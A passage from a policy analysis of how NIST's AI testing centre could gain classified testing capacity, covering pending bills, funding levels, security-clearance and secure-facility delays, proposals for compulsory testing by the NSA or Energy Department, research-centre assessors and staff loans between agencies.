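Owning the capacity would let the centre choose its own questions and repeat the same classified test on each new model, but it would cost far more and could change how companies and foreign governments see NIST. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, called NIST's international influence "unmatched" in a statement in the Office of Sen. Todd Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), and wants Congress to strengthen the centre. Senator Budd and Representative Himes also value the Commerce Department's role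 in testing. None of them has said that classified work would damage NIST's standing, but there is a risk that it would, because a foreign institute gets less from a partner that cannot explain its results, and a company may wonder which intelligence agency will read them.

Britain's experience suggests that the risk is manageable. UK AISI is part of a civilian department and works with British intelligence and defence agencies, but American companies give it unreleased models.

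### More money for the centre

The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would establish the centre in law. It has probably advanced the furthest of these proposals. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. That is twice what the centre received in 2026, but less than the $27 million that NIST requested for 2027. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

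In committee, Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, but he withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million but worried about the bill's chances later. A broader draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year for each technical employee, $20 million would pay for 57 people and $100 million for about 285, with nothing left for computers or secure rooms.

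Obernolte's bill would also widen the centre's job from unclassified tests to both classified and unclassified ones, arranged through voluntary agreements with companies. The tests would cover cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. But the bill does not mention the clearances or secure facilities that the centre would need for classified tests.

The bill is more helpful on hiring. It would let the centre appoint up to 15 experts at salaries as high as the vice president's, roughly $290,000. That is much less than a leading AI company might pay, but it could attract a specialist with a security clearance from another part of government. Obernolte proposed removing the limit of 15 but withdrew that amendment too.

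If companies lent the centre their models, it would need their consent to publish what they told it, and no government body could use that information to regulate them. These protections would partly address the worry that a larger, more secretive centre would deter companies.

The whole arrangement would expire after five years. That may be long enough to hire testers, but it is a short time to use a secure building, and an experienced weapons scientist might not leave a permanent job for a temporary one.

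### How long clearances and secure rooms take

Even with a generous budget, NIST could not quickly build a classified testing team, because security clearances take time. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most federal background investigations, reported in late 2024 that new Top Secret cases took about eight months on average, excluding the slowest tenth. The government's target was 114 days. The agency has since worked to reduce its backlog, so the wait may now be shorter.

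An eight-month delay is long in AI development. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 28 September, 81 days later, OpenAI announced that it would not release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. A tester whom NIST hired in July would probably have missed both events.

There seems to be no comparable official average for secure rooms. For a room that will hold sensitive intelligence, an accrediting official has to approve the plans before construction starts and inspect the finished room. The computers inside need a separate approval, and a frontier model needs many computers. A new testing suite would probably take more than a year, although converting an existing secure room would be quicker.

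The centre can avoid some of these delays by continuing to hire only people who already hold clearances, though that leaves few candidates. It can also share another agency's approved room under a written agreement. Sharing a room would be the sensible way to start, but the centre would again depend on another agency.

### Partnerships written into law

A law could oblige other agencies to help NIST. The closest bill is the TEST AI Act, which Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced in May 2025 with two Republicans and two other Democrats. Under it, NIST would run a pilot programme of "testbeds" (facilities for rigorous and repeatable tests) in coordination with the Department of Energy.

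The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Departments of Commerce and Energy 180 days to sign a memorandum giving NIST access to Energy's staff, facilities and other resources. They would have to reassess the memorandum every two years. But NIST would get this access only "as determined by the Secretary of Energy", so the Energy Department would still decide how much to provide. The bill also authorises no money.

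The pilot would develop ways to measure AI systems that federal agencies use, including their reliability, privacy and bias. That purpose does not cover testing whether someone could use a commercial model to make a nerve agent. Sen. Luján's office had described a TEST AI Act, apparently an earlier version, that would set up "classified testbeds as necessary", but the 2025 text does not mention classified work.

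The timetable is also tight. If each step took all the time allowed, the departments would sign the memorandum after 180 days, set up an advisory group 90 days later and receive its strategy a year after that. NIST would then have 95 days to build testbeds that follow the strategy.

The bill's sponsors say it would put into law the "ongoing collaboration" between NIST and the Department of Energy on evaluating models, according to Capitol Releases. This is slight evidence that the two were working together, though sponsors have a reason to present a bill as a modest step. CDO Magazine (2025) reported that an earlier version passed the Senate Commerce Committee but never reached a floor vote. PolicySoup's *TEST AI Act of 2025* still listed the new bill as in committee in mid-2026.

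Senators Todd Young (R-Indiana) and Maria Cantwell (D-Washington) have a related bill that would authorise the centre and create testbeds with the national laboratories, according to the Office of Sen. Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026). An earlier version passed committee by voice vote in 2024, according to MeriTalk.

Obernolte's bill would require the centre's director to consult Energy, Defense, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, but it would not require any of them to lend the centre resources. The bill's reporting rules may be more useful. The Commerce Secretary would have to tell Congress each year about these consultations and any staff shortage. The director would also have a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. This access would have helped in June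 2026, when Executive Order 14409 gave NIST only an advisory role in designing the cyber tests.

A stronger law would require each partner to supply a set amount of help each year and would pay for it. The Department of Energy might owe NIST 500 days of laboratory scientists' time, for example, and receive money to hire replacements for their usual work. Neither Obernolte's bill nor the TEST AI Act contains anything like this. The department would probably object to a fixed number, since a crisis elsewhere could make the same scientists more valuable at their own laboratories.

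The annual defence authorisation act is an obvious way to pass a small AI bill, because Congress approves one almost every year and often attaches other measures to it. The AI law that Obernolte's bill would amend passed as part of the act for fiscal 2021. Congress also used the fiscal 2026 act to order AI testing directly, requiring the Defense Department to set up a team to assess the AI models it uses. That should help the military choose its tools, but it does little for NIST.

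### The push for compulsory tests

In September 2026, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence, and several lawmakers from both parties called for government testing. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their bill. The bill would require testing and place it in the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

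Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, wanted the NSA to test whether powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that their American AI Security Act would make developers give the agency full access to these models before release.

Companies can refuse every test under the present system, a problem that compulsory access would solve and more money would not. But the NSA's expertise is in codes and computer networks. To test for biological weapons, it would need biologists, most likely from the Energy Department, Homeland Security or the Defense Department's own laboratories. The bill would therefore leave the NSA relying on outside experts much as NIST does now, though the NSA has more money and its own secure computers.

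The push made little progress that month. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before a recess lasting until after the November election. Lau and colleagues reported that Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord that relies on internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee. The reported terms include no new testing role for an agency. Three senators, including Majority Leader John Thune, were still negotiating their own bill, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

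Cantwell, who was not part of those talks, published her own plan on 7 October. Under it, NIST would write standards for frontier models, and the government and outside groups would continuously test the models against them. This would give NIST more authority than any other proposal would. NIST would also no longer need to do the secret tests itself, since it could set the standard and let a cleared agency check whether a model met it. But the plan has no legislative text or budget, and her committee's staff had not yet decided how to enforce it.

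### Research centres with cleared staff

On 9 October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal by Mingyan (Iris) Liu to bring federally funded research and development centres into the NSA's cyber testing as outside assessors. Universities or non-profits run these centres mainly for a government sponsor. Liu suggests four that already do classified work on cybersecurity or AI: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing.

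The process would work like this:

1. The agencies named in Executive Order 14409 build the secret benchmark, as they do now.
2. A company volunteers a model. The Defense Department assigns the test to one of the centres, and the company gives that centre access.
3. The centre tests the model on isolated, secure computers and keeps full records.
4. It reports whether the model exceeds the threshold, falls short of it or cannot be placed with confidence.
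5. The NSA's director makes the final decision.

Liu estimates in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) that the first year would cost $30–75 million and each later year $20–50 million. The centres would start with 15 to 30 evaluations a year, which works out at roughly $0.7 million to $3.3 million per evaluation after the first year. They would need 38 to 58 full-time staff, a figure Liu calls hypothetical because the centres do not publish how many people their projects need. Even 58 is less than 1% of the 6,053 staff-years that Congress allows the Defense Department to use at such centres.

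Liu's proposal to give the testing to centres that already have cleared people and secure rooms is the most complete answer to the shortage of both, but it would do little for NIST. Liu rejected NIST's own centre for the job because it has too little money to test models within 30 days and is not a national-security body. NIST would instead write public criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive powerful models early, which Liu estimates would cost $2.5 million at first and less than $1 million a year afterwards.

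Liu favours outside assessors mainly for their independence. AI companies do not pay the research centres, so the centres have no financial reason to judge a model leniently. They are less independent of the government, because all four have sponsors among the agencies carrying out the order, and the NSA itself sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses centre. That centre's researchers might well catch a technical mistake, but they would be slower to tell their main customer that the threshold was wrong. The Government Accountability Office has also criticised such centres over weak oversight and contracts awarded without competition. Liu replies that these problems concern management and cost, and do not much affect the quality of the work.

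NIST could use the same idea for its own tests. It already sponsors a cybersecurity research centre run by MITRE, and most of the Department of Energy's national laboratories have the same legal form. The obstacle is money, because the $579,000 for services from other federal bodies in NIST's 2027 expansion request would not pay for one evaluation at Liu's lowest price.

### Staff loans and joint teams

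Of these proposals, staff loans from other agencies to NIST could begin soonest. An NSA hacker who joined NIST's centre for a year would already have a clearance and a good idea of what real attackers do. A physicist from Los Alamos would probably have a Q clearance, which covers nuclear secrets. IFP has suggested such loans as a stopgap. Obernolte's bill only asks the Commerce Secretary to report each year on staff gaps and recommend remedies, which could include temporary assignments from other agencies.

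Under federal spending rules, an agency can generally lend an employee free of charge only if the work also serves the lender's own purposes or costs it very little. The NSA and the Department of Energy could probably argue that testing AI models serves their purposes, since both want to know what the models can do. Most laboratory scientists work for contractors, and NIST could borrow them under a separate law for up to two years at a time, extendable to four.

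The harder problem is that agencies are especially reluctant to lend the experts NIST needs most. They can also recall anyone they lend. Borrowed experts could not bring their classified files to an ordinary office in Washington or San Francisco, so they might spend the year giving general advice.

It may work better for the centre to send its own testers to other agencies. It could place two at the NSA and two at one of Energy's weapons laboratories, which already have the secure rooms, networks and files. The testers would contribute their skill with models and see how a secret test worked, whereas the Energy–Commerce memorandum offers NIST only the results. Based on IFP's estimate, four people would cost about $1.4 million a year.

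Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for such teams, though Budd wants the centre and the NSA to work together. The testers would need the right clearances, and the agencies would have to sign a new agreement. Congress would not need to approve the agreement, so either agency could also end it on its own.
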